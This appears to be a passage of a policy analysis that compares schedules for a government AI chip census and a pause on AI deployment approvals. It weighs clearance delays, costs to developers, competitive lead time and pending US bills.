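A government could finish the census before it pauses approvals, start both on the same day, or keep the pause in place until the census is complete. To compare these options, suppose it announces its plan on day 1 and wants normal approvals to resume by day 180. Operators have 30 days to answer the census, and officials have 30 days to query returns that don't match power or sales records.

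How the form is cleared makes the biggest difference to the schedule. With emergency clearance, or a cleared form already on file, officials would have the checked returns by about day 63. With ordinary clearance at its slowest, they would have them on day 195, or on day 165 if the White House budget office decided as early as it could. The table uses day 195. It also allows 117 days after checking to draft rules, consult the public and restart approvals, as in the timetable suggested earlier.

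| Order of work | Clearance | Returns checked | Pause | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census first | Fast | Day 63 | Days 63 to 180 | None |
| Census first | Ordinary | Day 195 | Days 195 to 312 | 132 days |
| Both together | Fast | Day 63 | Days 1 to 180 | None |
| Both together | Ordinary | Day 195 | Days 1 to 180 | Census is 15 days too late |
| Census as a condition | Fast | Day 63 | Days 1 to 180 | None, unless disputes remain |
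| Census as a condition | Ordinary | Day 195 | Days 1 to 195, or to 312 | 15 days, or 132 if the draft rules wait |

Taking the census first makes the pause about two months shorter. In the earlier example of a developer with monthly revenue of $5 billion, a four-month pause would cost $2.5 billion instead of $5.25 billion. But developers would have 63 days' warning, enough to rush out whatever they had nearly finished. A routine census that began before anyone had proposed a pause would avoid this, but operators would have less reason to answer it promptly.

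Starting the pause and the census together gives no warning, but it uses the waiting time well if clearance is fast. Officials would have 27 days between receiving the checked returns and publishing draft rules on day 90. They could then take a second count dated day 90, receive it by day 120 and check it by day 150, just in time for the final rules. Without the second count, they would restart approvals using six-month-old figures. If clearance took the ordinary time, the census would contribute nothing to the rules, and the public would still bear the full burden of the pause.

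Making the census a condition for lifting the pause guarantees that officials will have the figures before approvals resume, but it also means that delays in the census could prolong the pause. A cloud company whose rivals were waiting for approval could gain by filing late. Officials also can't prove that a census is complete. The returns arrive on day 33, so if officials spent nine months checking them, as long as inspectors spent in South Africa, the pause would last until about day 300.

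Pausing approvals during the count could use up much of the United States' lead in AI. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. For models the public can use, the gap is now closer to three months.

Applying the condition to each company separately would be safer. S. 4214, Sanders's U.S. Senate bill on data-centre construction, contains a version of this. It would let the Energy Secretary make future permits depend on compliance with the bill's freeze and reporting rules. In a deployment pause, a developer that had declared its own chips could get a decision on the planned date, while one that hadn't would wait. The agency could publish the national response rate and number of unexplained chips, then restart approvals on schedule.

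All these calendars are for an agency that already exists. S. 5616 would have put model reviews and data-centre reporting in one office, but the U.S. Senate text gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to set it up and required the Senate to confirm its head. A six-month pause that began when the bill became law could have ended just as the office opened. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department 90 days to start an evaluation programme and 360 days to send Congress a permanent plan, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. A pause tied to that plan would last about a year.

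### Whether either measure needs the other

The argument for pausing approvals without a census is that officials can stop a closed model without knowing where its chips are. In June 2026, the export controls on Anthropic ended public access to two models within hours. Lau and colleagues note that Commerce kept the right to reconsider when it lifted the controls, and the department could presumably act as quickly again. If the review is mainly about how to test models, its staff would do better to spend six months testing them than collecting serial numbers from data-centre operators.

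A halt to training depends on a census much more than a pause on deployment approvals does. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would require governments to locate existing chips and track new ones, because a company can train a model in private. A public launch is easy to see without a census, and a count of chips wouldn't reveal whether a company's staff were using a new model.

A census without a pause would not keep new deployments from users or cost developers sales. Officials could take the 165 to 195 days that ordinary clearance requires, consult operators about the form, and correct the first round of mistakes before anything depended on the answers. The figures would also help in emergencies unrelated to a pause, such as when officials need to find who could be running a dangerous open-weight model. But without a pause, the agency would lose its leverage over developers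 with pending applications and would have to rely on fines.

The pause therefore depends on the census only for some decisions, chiefly whether to allow the release of weights and how many copies of a risky model to permit, and the census depends on the pause even less. A government that already collected returns every quarter could begin a pause with its latest count and ask operators only for an update. One without a census could still pause closed models while it wrote rules for testing them, but should put off decisions about releasing weights until it had the figures.
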